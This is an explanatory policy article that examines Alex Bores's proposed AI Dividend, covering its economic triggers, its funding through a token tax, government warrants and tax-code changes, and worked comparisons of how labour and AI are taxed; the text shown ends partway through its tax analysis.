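# Alex Bores's AI Dividend: direct payments to Americans funded by taxes on AI

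## What Alex Bores proposed and what the plan leaves open

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, proposed the AI Dividend in April 2026 while running for Congress. Under the plan, the federal government would begin making payments to Americans if artificial intelligence displaced workers on a large scale. A tax on AI use, public stakes in AI companies and changes to taxes on labour and capital would fund the payments.

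Bores studied labour relations at Cornell, holds a master's degree in computer science, and worked for the data company Palantir from 2014 to 2019. He won his Assembly seat in 2022 and co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most powerful AI models. He lost the congressional primary in June 2026. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in September he launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to unite the AI advocacy groups Democrats already trust.

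### From basic income to a dividend

Bores started from universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no test of need or work. In December 2025 he told Zeballos-Roig, for *AI is coming for jobs* (2025), that such an income would be "part of that solution" to the disruption AI might bring, though not the sole answer. He was already attaching a condition, that AI companies produced "truly untold riches".

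Bores's campaign introduced the word "dividend" on 12 February 2026, in a wide-ranging AI platform. The dividend was one line among the workforce measures, alongside tax incentives for retraining and a requirement that companies report AI-related job changes. Taxes on large AI companies would fund it, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* (2023) had already used the name for a proposal that AI companies pay into a public fund, starting at a tenth of a cent for every word their models generated, in exchange for a licence to train on public data. That scheme tied the dividend to the use of data rather than to job losses.

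On 20 April 2026 Bores's team turned the line into a policy memo. The memo defines the dividend as a "direct payment program that kicks in if and when AI meaningfully displaces American ...", as quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. In New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), Bores said the dividend plan followed up on his 43-point framework. In February the money was to come from taxing large AI companies, but by April the plan included a tax on AI consumption, which those companies' customers may end up paying.

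### Triggers, money and uses

The fullest account of the plan comes from Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, an article for the New York civic group Citizens Union. Payments would start on a trigger, meaning a measured economic condition that sets them going without a new political decision. Bores names three:

- a sustained fall in labour force participation, the share of civilians aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work;
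- "wage compression" in the sectors that AI affects;
- a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity (output per hour of work) that job growth does not match.

He joins these with an "or", so presumably any one of them would do.

Some of this wording will need to be fixed before it can be written into law. Bores evidently uses "wage compression" to mean that AI pushes pay down, but economists generally use it for a narrowing gap between high and low earners, which can happen because low pay rises. The productivity trigger also does not require anyone to lose a job. It would be met if output rose sharply while employment stayed flat, which fits poorly with a memo that defines the whole programme by displacement.

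The money would come first from a token tax. AI companies usually bill by the token, the small unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces, so the tax would bring in more as people use more AI. The memo calls it a "modest tax on AI consumption". The article limits the tax to commercial consumption, but Bores still treated that limit as a possibility the day after the launch, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026).

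The federal government would also use warrants to take stakes in frontier AI firms, the companies that build the most capable models. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. Bores wants warrants that are "out of the money", with a strike price well above today's share price, so that they pay only if the company succeeds on an enormous scale.

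Bores would also change the tax code. A company can deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit over several years, which is called depreciation. When it hires someone, it owes payroll tax, the tax on wages that employers and workers pay to fund Social Security and Medicare. Bores thinks this is backwards because it can make replacing a person cheaper than employing one. He would allow less depreciation on AI investment "when it leads to less work", and he would make hiring cheaper. Only the first change raises money. If he makes hiring cheaper by lowering payroll tax, Social Security and Medicare would lose funding, so the tax-code changes may not raise money overall.

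Bores told Klein that a wealth tax could contribute too, though he filed it under "boring things".

The revenue would fund direct payments to Americans, worker transition and education, and public capacity to govern AI, including independent oversight. Bores doesn't say how it would be divided. In his article, the revenue flows to all three once the thresholds are met. Taken literally, this would delay the oversight money until AI had already upended the labour market, which would be late to start oversight. Bores was probably simplifying, and his February platform proposed independent safety testing without that condition.

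### What a trigger changes

A universal basic income would go to everyone from the first year, whether or not anybody had lost work. In a Semafor debate, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute put the cost of $1,000 a month for every American at $3.7 trillion a year, about half of today's federal budget. A payment that starts only when a trigger is met would cost nothing until then. After that it may cost just as much, in years when falling wages or employment were reducing the government's ordinary revenue.

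The trigger would also let Congress vote once, in advance, on a rule. Payments would then depend on economic data and not on what Bores calls "political discretion". This could save people who have lost their jobs months of waiting for an emergency bill. But the plan relies heavily on measurement. Unlike a basic income, the AI Dividend requires a finding about the state of the economy and, at least where Bores has written AI into the trigger itself, about what caused it. In those cases, someone must decide which sectors AI has affected and how much of a rise in productivity it has driven.

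Bores does not strictly separate the two ideas. He told Klein that the revenue could fund a universal basic income, job retraining or a broader safety net. Under the memo's definition, a triggered programme could pay out something very like a basic income, or it could pay only people who have lost their jobs.

### The arguments for it

Bores's main argument is that the dividend is insurance. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect because they could not afford to be caught unprepared. He therefore doesn't need to forecast mass unemployment, and this makes one common objection much weaker. Bourne wrote that it seems "fruitless" to debate a large new entitlement for a labour-market collapse nobody has yet seen. He pointed to unemployment of 4.3% and to early evidence from the AI company Anthropic, which found slower hiring of young workers in the most exposed occupations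 but no rise in unemployment there. This is evidence against starting payments now, but a much weaker argument against a rule that starts them only if the labour market worsens. (Bourne was mainly answering Elon Musk's call for a "universal high income", which has no such rule.) The remaining objection is that, like an insurance premium, the plan would cost AI users whatever they pay in tax, and shareholders whatever they give up in warrants, before any collapse had happened.

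The comparison with fire insurance fits less well on the question of who gets the money. A fire policy pays the household whose house burned, and pays roughly what it lost. Klein raised this problem with Bores using the example of a unionised truck driver who earns $80,000 to $120,000 a year until autonomous trucks take the job. If a basic income then paid both the driver and Klein $37,000, the driver would still be far worse off than before, while Klein, who still has his job, would get a windfall.

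Bores conceded that basic income by itself is "insufficient". He would add the tax changes, which should slow the replacement of workers, and retraining, though he agreed that its track record is really bad. He also suggested that governments keep requiring existing permits and licences for another five or ten years, so that people who spent years earning one could turn it into a stake in the new business. These are sensible things to try, but none of them would make a flat payment match what each person lost. To be insurance in the ordinary sense, the dividend would have to pay more to the driver than to Klein.

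The plan deals better with another difference from fire insurance. Fire insurers stay solvent because few houses burn in the same year, whereas mass displacement would bring in the claims all at once and might soon exhaust an ordinary reserve. Warrants suit that problem unusually well because they are worth most when AI companies have become immensely valuable, and Bores assumes this is also when those companies will have replaced a great deal of human labour. But AI could displace many workers while competition kept the profits of any one AI company low, and the warrants would then pay nothing when the claims arrived.

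One objection to insuring against AI is that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. Bores says he heard this argument in his own economics classes, and he answers that the makers of AI are the first to state that their goal is to replace all human labour. This is true of some of them. An article from the Economic Security Project cites the founders of Mechanize, a startup, who want to automate the entire workforce within 30 years; one of them expected a universal basic income to support the people laid off. Having this goal is weak evidence that the companies will achieve it, and Bores grants that they may not, but it is a reason to plan for the possibility, which is all an argument for insurance requires.

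Bourne replies with comparative advantage, the principle that a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth employing at the tasks where the disadvantage is smallest. As machines take over some tasks, people move to others, and new industries appear. The principle gives some reason to expect that people will find work, but it doesn't guarantee that the new work will pay as much as the old. A truck driver who finds a new job at half the wage has lost income but doesn't count as unemployed. Bores's wage trigger is meant to cover that case.

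Bores also makes an argument about ownership, separate from the one about insurance. AI companies, he writes, built their wealth from "our data, our ideas, our work", so the gains should flow back to the public. Klein made the same point about his own books, which he said the companies had fed into their systems along with everybody else's. If the public has earned a share by supplying the material, the companies owe that share whether or not anyone loses a job, and they owe it to the employed podcaster as much as to the driver. The 2023 proposal reached roughly that conclusion. Bores uses the ownership argument to justify taking the money and the insurance argument to justify holding the payments back. The two arguments are compatible, but they imply opposite answers about whom to pay and when, and Bores does not choose between them in the memo.

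His last argument is that there is little time left to act. Bores told Klein that Americans worked about 60 hours a week a century ago and work about 40 now, at a higher standard of living, and he credits unions and legislation for the change. If AI quickly removes the need for workers, they may lose their leverage before they have used it. He also said that a government asking for warrants today would be sharing in the upside, which venture capitalists would applaud, but that asking after one company has won would be seizing wealth. This is persuasive for warrants, since a strike price far above the current value makes them fairly cheap for a company to give away now. It is less so for the taxes, because Congress can pass a token tax or change depreciation in any year it has the votes, and Bores fears only that the votes will be harder to find later.

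He also presented the plan as a test of the industry's sincerity. AI executives have warned of job losses and floated ways to share their companies' wealth. Bores told Axios that backing the dividend would show they believed what they were saying, and that otherwise he would consider their talk "window dressing". The test is a little unfair, as a company could favour sharing the gains but dislike this way of doing it, particularly when the plan doesn't specify the tax rates.

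### What the plan leaves open

The plan has no thresholds. It does not specify how far labour force participation must fall, or for how long, before the decline counts as "sustained". It also does not specify which agency would decide this. Bores gives conditions for starting the payments but not for ending them.

Bores would restrict tax depreciation where AI "leads to less work", but the plan gives tax inspectors no way to distinguish a computer system that replaced a clerk from one that made the clerk faster. He describes the token tax as "modest" but gives no rate. He also doesn't specify the warrants' share of each company, strike price or expiry date, or say whether companies would have to grant them or would receive something in return.

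The plan leaves open whether payments would go to all Americans or to displaced workers, and how large and frequent they would be, so the possible costs vary widely. Bourne's total implies about 308 million recipients. Paying that many people $100 a month would cost about $370 billion a year, while paying them the $37,000 a year in Klein's example would cost more than $11 trillion, about one and a half times the federal budget.

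Bores also leaves unclear whether the government would collect the taxes before a trigger is met. He writes that the safety net should grow as AI grows, which suggests a token tax from the day the law takes effect. AI users would then pay, perhaps for many years, towards a benefit that might never come, and Congress would have to leave the accumulating money unspent. If the government waited for the trigger, nobody would pay early, but there would be no reserve when the first payments went out. In either case, the government would have to get the warrants early, because their price is low only while the companies have not yet succeeded.

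## Deciding when the payments start

To write Bores's three triggers into law, Congress would have to choose a statistic, a baseline and a threshold for each, and decide how many months the economy must stay past the threshold. It would also have to decide whether one trigger is enough to start the payments and what ends them. Bores has proposed no numbers, so anyone testing the idea has to make them up. With fairly ordinary choices, two of the three triggers appeared to be met in November 2026, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. Unemployment was 4.0% and falling at the time.

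### Labour force participation

The participation rate comes from a monthly survey of households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that compiles the official jobs figures, published November's rate in *The Employment Situation* (2026) four days after the month ended. The rate was 61.8%, down from 62.5% in November 2025. Suppose payments began once the rate had been at least half a percentage point below its level a year earlier for six months in a row. November's fall of 0.7 point is large enough to count toward those six months.

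Most of that fall is a statistical artefact. Each January the bureau updates the population estimates it uses to weight the survey, so that the answers match the country's mix of ages, sexes and races. The 2026 update contained fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women aged 65 and over, most of whom don't. In *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the bureau calculated that the new weights alone lowered participation by 0.4 point. The bureau does not revise earlier months to match, so every year-on-year comparison during 2026 compares a figure based on the new weights with one based on the old. Without the change in weights, the fall is about 0.3 point, which doesn't meet the trigger.

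A law could avoid this by using the figures in the bureau's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*, which carry the new weights back to April 2020. These are rougher than the official figures because the bureau assumed that the whole change in the population's make-up applied evenly from that date. The six-month condition would also need a clause for missing months. The government shutdown stopped the bureau from collecting the October 2025 survey, so October 2026 has nothing to be compared with.

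Ageing also lowers participation, whatever happens to technology. Economists usually deal with this by looking only at people aged 25 to 54. The Joint Economic Committee's *January 2026 Employment Update* compared January 2025 with January 2026, before the new weights came in. Overall participation fell by 0.1 point, while participation at ages 25 to 54 rose by 0.6 point to 84.1%, which Employ America, a research group, described as its highest level in nearly 25 years. A trigger limited to this age group would leave out retirements, but it would also leave out everyone under 25, for whom the evidence of displacement by AI is strongest.

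A more basic problem is that mass layoffs don't lower the participation rate until people give up looking for work, because job seekers still count as part of the labour force. Between early 2008 and early 2010 American employers shed more than eight million jobs, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. The half-point rule would have started payments only when the figures for about December 2009 came out, some six months after the recession officially ended. In 2020 participation dropped from about 63.3% in February to about 60.1% in April, but the six-month condition would have delayed payments until October.

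The payments would then have stopped in the spring of 2021. Participation that April was about one and a half points higher than in April 2020, though still well below its pre-pandemic level. A rule that compares participation with the previous year stops the payments once participation stops falling, even if it hasn't recovered. That is a serious defect when the lost jobs may never come back. A fixed baseline, such as the average for 2025, would avoid it, but the law would then have to correct for ageing, which lowers participation and would eventually start the payments even without job losses from AI.

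The employment–population ratio, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job, would serve Bores better. It comes from the same survey and falls as soon as people lose work. The ratio fell from 59.6% in November 2025 to 59.3% in November 2026, but it would have risen slightly if the new weights had not lowered it by 0.5 point.

Either measure could miss real displacement confined to a small part of the workforce. The survey covers a population of about 276 million, so half a percentage point is nearly 1.4 million people. If AI eliminated half a million entry-level office jobs and all those workers stopped looking for work, the participation rate would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

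### Pay in the affected sectors

The obvious statistic for the second trigger is average hourly earnings, which the bureau publishes by industry with the monthly jobs report. The national average was $38.10 in November, 3.0% more than a year earlier. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) compares this with inflation of 3.7% over roughly the same period, which means real pay fell by about 0.7%. If the law required a real fall of half a percent, the country as a whole would have met that condition in November because prices rose faster than pay.

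The same rule gives odd results when applied to past downturns. In mid-2008, when oil was expensive and inflation reached 5.6%, real pay was falling. A year later prices were about 2% lower, so real pay was rising even as unemployment climbed toward 10%. In April 2020, the worst month of job losses on record, restaurants and shops laid off millions of low-paid staff. Average hourly earnings jumped to about 8% above the year before because the people still working were better paid.

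This could happen with AI too. If a law firm or bank stops hiring juniors and keeps its senior staff, average pay in the sector goes up. The Employment Cost Index, a quarterly series that holds the mix of jobs constant, is less vulnerable to this. But it tracks only the pay of jobs that still exist, so it misses the salaries graduates would have earned if they had been hired.

Inflation is easier to deal with, because the law could compare pay in the affected sectors with pay elsewhere. Payments could start once pay in those sectors had grown, say, one percentage point more slowly for a year. But the official categories don't identify those sectors well. AI affects particular tasks, while the monthly figures group workers by their employer's industry, so a programmer at a hospital counts under health care. The bureau's survey of wages by occupation would fit better, but it comes out once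 a year and pools three years of responses, so it would be slow to show a change.

A fall in employment in a sector where AI is likely to replace workers does not prove that AI caused it. Employment in financial activities has dropped by 129,000 since May 2025, which could reflect AI taking over clerical work or an ordinary contraction in lending.

If Bores's underlying worry is that AI will move income from workers to owners, the labour share, which is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, measures that shift more directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.9%. But the share had been declining for years before workers began using chatbots, so a trigger set at a record low would respond to a trend that AI did not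 begin.

### Productivity without jobs

The third trigger depends on productivity (output per hour) and hours worked, both of which the bureau publishes each quarter. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), its August release, shows that second-quarter productivity was 2.2% higher than a year earlier and hours were 0.2% higher. Suppose the rule required productivity to rise by at least 3.5% over four quarters while hours grew by less than 0.5%. Hours would already meet the rule, but productivity growth, which is near its average since 1947, would be 1.3 percentage points too low.

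Measuring productivity growth over four quarters rather than one can change whether the productivity condition is met. Productivity grew at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, meaning it would grow 3.6% in a year if that quarter's pace continued, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The actual increase over the year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In November, the condition would have been met under a law that used the annualised figure, but not under one that used the four-quarter figure.

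The first estimate arrives about five weeks after the quarter ends, and later estimates can change whether a threshold has been met. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2010) cut its figure for the first quarter of that year from 3.6% to 2.8%, which would have moved it below a 3.5% threshold. Job counts change even more. According to Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report*, annual revisions reduced job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Payments based on a first estimate might turn out to be a mistake, and the government would be unlikely to ask households for the money back.

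Recessions are the larger problem for this trigger, because employers often cut hours faster than output falls, which raises productivity. The rule would have been met in the year to the third quarter of 2009 and again in the year to the third quarter of 2020. In the first period, output fell by 3.5% and hours by 7.5%, so productivity rose by 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business labor productivity up 9.5 percent in third quarter 2009* (2009). In the second, which included the start of the pandemic, output fell by 3.4% and hours by 7.1%, so productivity rose by 4.0%, according to FloorDaily's *Productivity Rose 4.6% in Q3* (2020).

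A requirement that output also be growing would exclude them, but not the year to the first quarter of 2010, when output rose by 3.0%, hours fell by 3.0% and productivity rose by 6.1%. That year fits Bores's description of a surge in productivity without a matching rise in jobs, but it came twelve years before ChatGPT.

| Illustrative rule | Late 2026 | 2008–2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation at least 0.5 point below a year earlier, for six months | November passes (0.7 point), but not without the new weights; October has no comparison | Payments start on data for about December 2009 | Payments start on September data |
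| Real hourly pay at least 0.5% below a year earlier (national) | November passes (about 0.7%) | Passes in mid-2008, fails in mid-2009 | Fails in April, as average pay jumps |
| Productivity up at least 3.5% over four quarters, hours up less than 0.5% | Fails (productivity up 2.1%) | Passes | Passes |

Because Bores joins these tests with "or", meeting any one of them would be enough to start payments, so payments would have started in both recessions. Requiring all of them would be too strict, since the wage test would have blocked payments at the height of the pandemic.

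Another weakness of the jobs half of the productivity trigger is that slow job growth, which used to suggest that employers wanted fewer workers, may now suggest that few new workers are available. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and job growth averaged only 47,000 a month over three months. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that with net immigration near zero, this pace was fast enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because an economy near full employment has few idle people left to hire. A sensible rule would therefore compare hiring with the growth of the working-age population.

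### The evidence on AI and employment

National statistics could look normal while AI was already hurting some groups, and there is some evidence that this has begun. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compared occupations whose tasks AI can do with occupations whose tasks it mostly can't. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison controls for changes that affected each firm as a whole, so a bad year at a software company would not by itself produce the result.

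A trigger could easily miss this kind of loss. It fell on people too young to be well represented in the 25-to-54 figures, and it showed up far more in employment than in pay, so a wage trigger would have missed it. The study doesn't fully rule out other causes. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and then faced higher interest rates, which would have hurt young programmers anyway, but the pattern held when the economists excluded technology firms.

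Other work has found very little effect on workers. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. Their earnings and hours did not measurably change, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Denmark differs from the United States, and the records ended in 2024. Still, this is better evidence than most because the survey recorded who used chatbots, whereas the Stanford study infers exposure from occupation.

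The Budget Lab at Yale took a third approach in 2025, examining whether Americans were moving between occupations unusually fast. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of jobs changed only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and part of the change had begun before the release. This measure would detect an upheaval in the job market, but probably not the loss of a few hundred thousand junior jobs.

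*AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a research review from the International Center for Law & Economics, reconciles these results reasonably well. Experiments on writing, programming, customer support and similar work found that AI cut task times by 15% to more than 50%. But most datasets through 2025 showed little economy-wide loss of jobs or pay, and the effects that did appear were concentrated in entry-level work in exposed occupations. Rinehart (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that this gap exists partly because firms adopt AI unevenly and need to make other investments before faster tasks make the whole business more productive.

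The review also found that AI helps the least experienced workers most. If their pay rises to match, that increase could set off a carelessly drafted "wage compression" trigger and start the payments.

This evidence mostly covers 2023 to 2025, and AI has improved quickly since then, so it is a poor basis for predicting how many jobs AI will displace by 2028. It is more useful for predicting where displacement would appear first. A law that tracked employment among people in their early twenties separately would be more likely to detect displacement than one that relied on any of the three national triggers.

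### Counting AI layoffs

It is hard to establish that AI caused a job loss, even inside one company. A firm that adopts AI, loses a contract and cuts a tenth of its staff in the same quarter may not know how many of those jobs it would have kept without AI. Some losses happen at firms that use no AI, because a competitor does and has lowered its prices. AI also creates jobs, and Rainey attributes November's growth in manufacturing employment partly to investment in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its productivity figures reflect many things, from capital investment to managerial skill, so they don't isolate AI's effect. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, looked at two years in which output grew faster than hours worked and listed early effects of AI as one possible explanation among several.

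Members of Congress have proposed asking employers directly. A House bill co-introduced by Sara Jacobs would require large employers and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In the Senate, two Republicans and two Democrats have introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a "substantial factor" and would also improve the bureau's forecasts of which occupations automation will affect. Another House bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, study the jobs that AI has created, lost or changed.

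These bills would produce information that nobody now collects systematically, and they deserve to pass for that reason alone. But the reports would be a weak basis for a trigger. Employers would be reporting layoffs, whereas much of the evidence so far, including Anthropic's finding of slower hiring, concerns young people whom companies never hired. The reports would also depend on what employers are willing to admit. Chief executives may now like to blame AI for cuts because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, but fewer would do so if that answer could help start a national programme and draw attention to their company.

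The government has tried to attribute job losses to a specific cause before. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962 and stopped taking new petitions in 2022, Labor Department investigators decided case by case whether imports had "contributed importantly" to a group of layoffs. This method can work for a factory that closed when its customers switched to foreign steel. But nobody used it to measure the state of the whole economy, and AI's role in job losses is harder to trace than that of imported steel.

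It may be better to leave AI out of the trigger. Households that lose their income need money whatever the cause, and a rule based on employment alone would mean the government didn't have to determine whether AI was responsible, which it can't do. But payments would also start in ordinary recessions, when AI companies' shares might have crashed with the rest of the market, leaving the warrants worthless. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring employment to stay low for a year or more while output grew. This would exclude the worst phase of a recession, though a weak recovery like that of 2010 might still trigger payments.

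### Triggers already in use

American law already contains an economic trigger of this kind. Unemployment insurance usually lasts up to 26 weeks, and since 1970 a programme called Extended Benefits has added up to 13 more when a state's labour market deteriorates. The extra payments start if at least 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits over a 13-week period and that rate is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. States may also adopt an alternative test based on an ordinary unemployment rate of at least 6.5%, and some of these states can add 20 weeks when unemployment reaches 8%. The Labor Department applies the formula and publishes a list of the states that qualify, without having to judge why people lost their jobs.

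The programme has the same weakness that the participation rule showed in 2021. After two years of high unemployment the baseline is high too, so a state can fail the 120% test even though its unemployed workers are no better off. Congress responded in December 2010 by temporarily letting states look back three years instead of two. The damage from AI might last decades, so a trigger for it could not use a moving baseline.

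The economist Claudia Sahm designed a simpler rule in 2019 to start direct payments to households early in a recession. It compares the three-month average unemployment rate with the lowest such average in the previous 12 months. If the gap reaches half a percentage point, a recession has probably begun. The rule would have started payments in early 2008, nearly two years before the participation rule, and in May 2020, five months before it. It would not start payments in 2026, because unemployment has fallen from 4.5% to 4.0% over the year.

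Sahm's rule was met in July 2024 but no recession followed, partly because immigration had brought in new jobseekers faster than employers hired them. For AI, the greater worry is that the rule would miss a slow rise in unemployment, since only a sudden jump meets it. If AI raised unemployment by 0.3 percentage points a year for ten years, the rate could go from 4% to 7% without ever meeting the test. A second, slower test that compares employment with a fixed level would have to cover that case.

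### Rule or vote

The pandemic is a difficult case for Bores's preference for data over political discretion. Congress passed the CARES Act in late March 2020, and cheques went out in April. Sahm's rule, about the fastest available, could not have triggered payments until the jobs report of 8 May. Legislators can act on news before it appears in the statistics, and they can distinguish an oil shock from a new technology, which none of these formulas can do.

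Congress acts much less reliably when an emergency drags on. In the summer of 2010, with unemployment above 9%, it let emergency jobless benefits lapse for about seven weeks while senators argued over the deficit. Displacement by AI would probably be more like 2010 than March 2020. It would arrive unevenly, economists would disagree about the cause, and the people first affected would be young and not well organised. In those conditions, even a crude rule that Congress adopted beforehand is worth having.

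The rule could start modest payments at a low threshold and increase them as employment fell further. A revision of a tenth of a point would then change the amount slightly rather than decide whether anything was paid. (One House bill on taxing AI uses a similar scale, with a rate that rises with unemployment.) Congress could keep the power to cancel payments by a vote, which would put the burden on those who wanted to stop them. It could then also stop payments triggered by a false alarm, like the one the 2026 population weights could have caused.

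An automatic rule would also put great pressure on the agency that supplies its numbers. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, even though no payments depended on the figures. If a tenth of a point could start or stop a programme that costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, a president would have a much stronger reason to choose who calculates the figures. The law should probably specify the formula in detail, including the exact data series, and require the bureau to publish any change of method well before it takes effect.

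## Changing how the tax code treats workers and machines

Bores writes that where AI substitutes for labour, the tax code is "actively subsidizing job elimination". This is about half right. Payroll tax makes workers more expensive, but companies can deduct wages from their profits just as they deduct spending on AI. His main remedy, limiting depreciation, would have little effect on an employer that cuts staff and buys AI as a service, because it has no servers to depreciate.

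### A million dollars spent three ways

A profitable American company that pays the 21% federal corporate income tax could spend $1 million on ten salaries of $100,000 each, on its own servers, or on an AI service that runs on another company's servers. This example ignores state taxes.

If it hires the ten people, it owes payroll tax of 7.65% on their salaries, or $76,500, and the workers pay the same amount out of their wages. The company deducts both the salaries and its share of the payroll tax from that year's taxable profit. If it buys servers, it can deduct their full cost in the first year, which is known as full expensing or 100% bonus depreciation. The allowance began to shrink in 2023, but the tax act of 2025 permanently restored it, according to JD Supra's *Tax Bytes* (2026). If the company buys an AI service, it deducts the fees as an ordinary expense, like an electricity bill.

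| | Ten employees | Own servers | AI as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer payroll tax | $76,500 | none | none |
| First-year deduction | $1,076,500 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Income tax saved | about $226,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Cost after tax | about $850,000 | $790,000 | $790,000 |
| Cost after tax if servers lose expensing | about $850,000 | about $813,000 | $790,000, plus any price rise |

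Each dollar the company spends on people, machines or a subscription costs it 79 cents after the deduction. The $60,000 difference comes entirely from payroll tax. The tax is a larger share of low and middle salaries than of high ones, because the Social Security part stops at $184,500 of salary in 2026. An employer pays 7.65% on a clerk's $40,000 salary but about 5.3% on a manager's $300,000 salary.

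If Congress ended expensing for AI servers, the company would have to deduct their cost on the ordinary schedule for computers, with 20% in the first year, 32% in the second and the rest over the next four. The deductions would still add up to $1 million, but a tax saving is worth less when it arrives later. At a discount rate of 7%, the $210,000 saving would be worth about $187,000 today. The company would lose about $23,000, little more than a third of the gap that payroll tax creates. Congress could go further and disallow part of the deduction, but it would then be taxing companies on money they had already spent.

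A company that buys AI as a service loses nothing directly, because its supplier is the one depreciating the servers. The supplier may raise its prices to recover its loss, which would require about 2.9% more revenue from each server. If servers account for half the cost of the service, the price would rise by about 1.5%. An employer that has replaced ten people with a $500,000 annual subscription would pay another $7,500 a year, which is very unlikely to make it reverse that decision.

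The change would barely affect most leading AI developers' own tax bills either. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A deduction is worth little to a company until it has profits. The limit would mainly affect profitable owners of data centres, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

### When the company borrows

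Bores's word "subsidizing" is accurate for some investments made with borrowed money, a case he doesn't mention. Companies can also deduct the interest on their debts, and together with expensing, that deduction can make an otherwise unprofitable investment profitable.

Imagine a server that costs $1 million, earns $1.07 million in a year and then breaks. If interest is 7%, the server just covers its costs. Expensing saves the company $210,000 in tax immediately, so it has to borrow only $790,000. A year later it repays $845,300 including interest, pays about $213,100 in tax on its revenue after deducting the interest, and has about $11,600 left, all of which comes from the Treasury. If the company could either expense the server or deduct the interest, but not both, it would break even, as it should.

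*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) derives the general rule that when a company borrows to buy equipment and deducts the full cost immediately, the effective tax rate on the investment is roughly the lender's tax rate minus the company's. The investment is subsidized whenever the lender's rate is lower, and pension funds usually pay no tax. Congress limits interest deductions to 30% of a measure of earnings, so a heavily indebted company can't get the subsidy on everything it borrows.

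This suggests a simpler reform than the one Bores proposes. Congress could keep expensing but stop companies from deducting interest on loans for the same equipment. That would remove the subsidy without anyone having to decide whether a server had replaced a worker. Companies would try to claim that their loans were for other purposes, so the rule would probably have to cover business interest in general.

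### The tax on labour and the tax on machines

Acemoglu and colleagues combined corporate tax, personal tax and depreciation into effective tax rates. The rate on a machine is the share of its return that is taxed away before the money reaches investors, and the rate on labour is the share of the cost of employing someone that goes to tax. They estimated the rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. More generous depreciation accounts for about half of the fall.

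Workers keep between $66.50 and $74.50 of every $100 an employer spends on labour, while investors keep about $95 of every $100 a machine returns. The 5% rate reflects the 2018 rules, which included full expensing. Congress has since restored full expensing, so the estimate is probably a better guide to 2026 than to 2024.

The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* puts the top federal rate at about 40% for both labour and capital. The capital figure combines the 21% a company pays on its profit with the 23.8% a rich shareholder can then pay on what is left. But Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that American households and the nonprofits serving them directly owned only 37% of corporate shares in 2018, and they treat the rest as held in funds and accounts that owe no further tax. Expensing also cancels the corporate tax on an investment that only just breaks even. The lower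 rate on capital is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to automate one more task, while very large profits from AI would face a rate closer to Cato's.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, makes Bores's argument without mentioning depreciation. A company that replaces a worker with an AI-powered robot saves the payroll tax, and he calls this "functionally a tax break". In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel accepts that the employer's payroll tax is the one significant asymmetry left. But he says economists generally expect workers to bear that tax through lower pay, in which case it doesn't penalise companies for employing people.

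That reply works only as long as wages can keep falling. Suppose a worker won't take the job for less than $50,000. The employer's payroll tax raises the cost of hiring that worker to $53,825. The employer then buys an AI service for $52,000 instead, although the worker would have done the job for $2,000 less.

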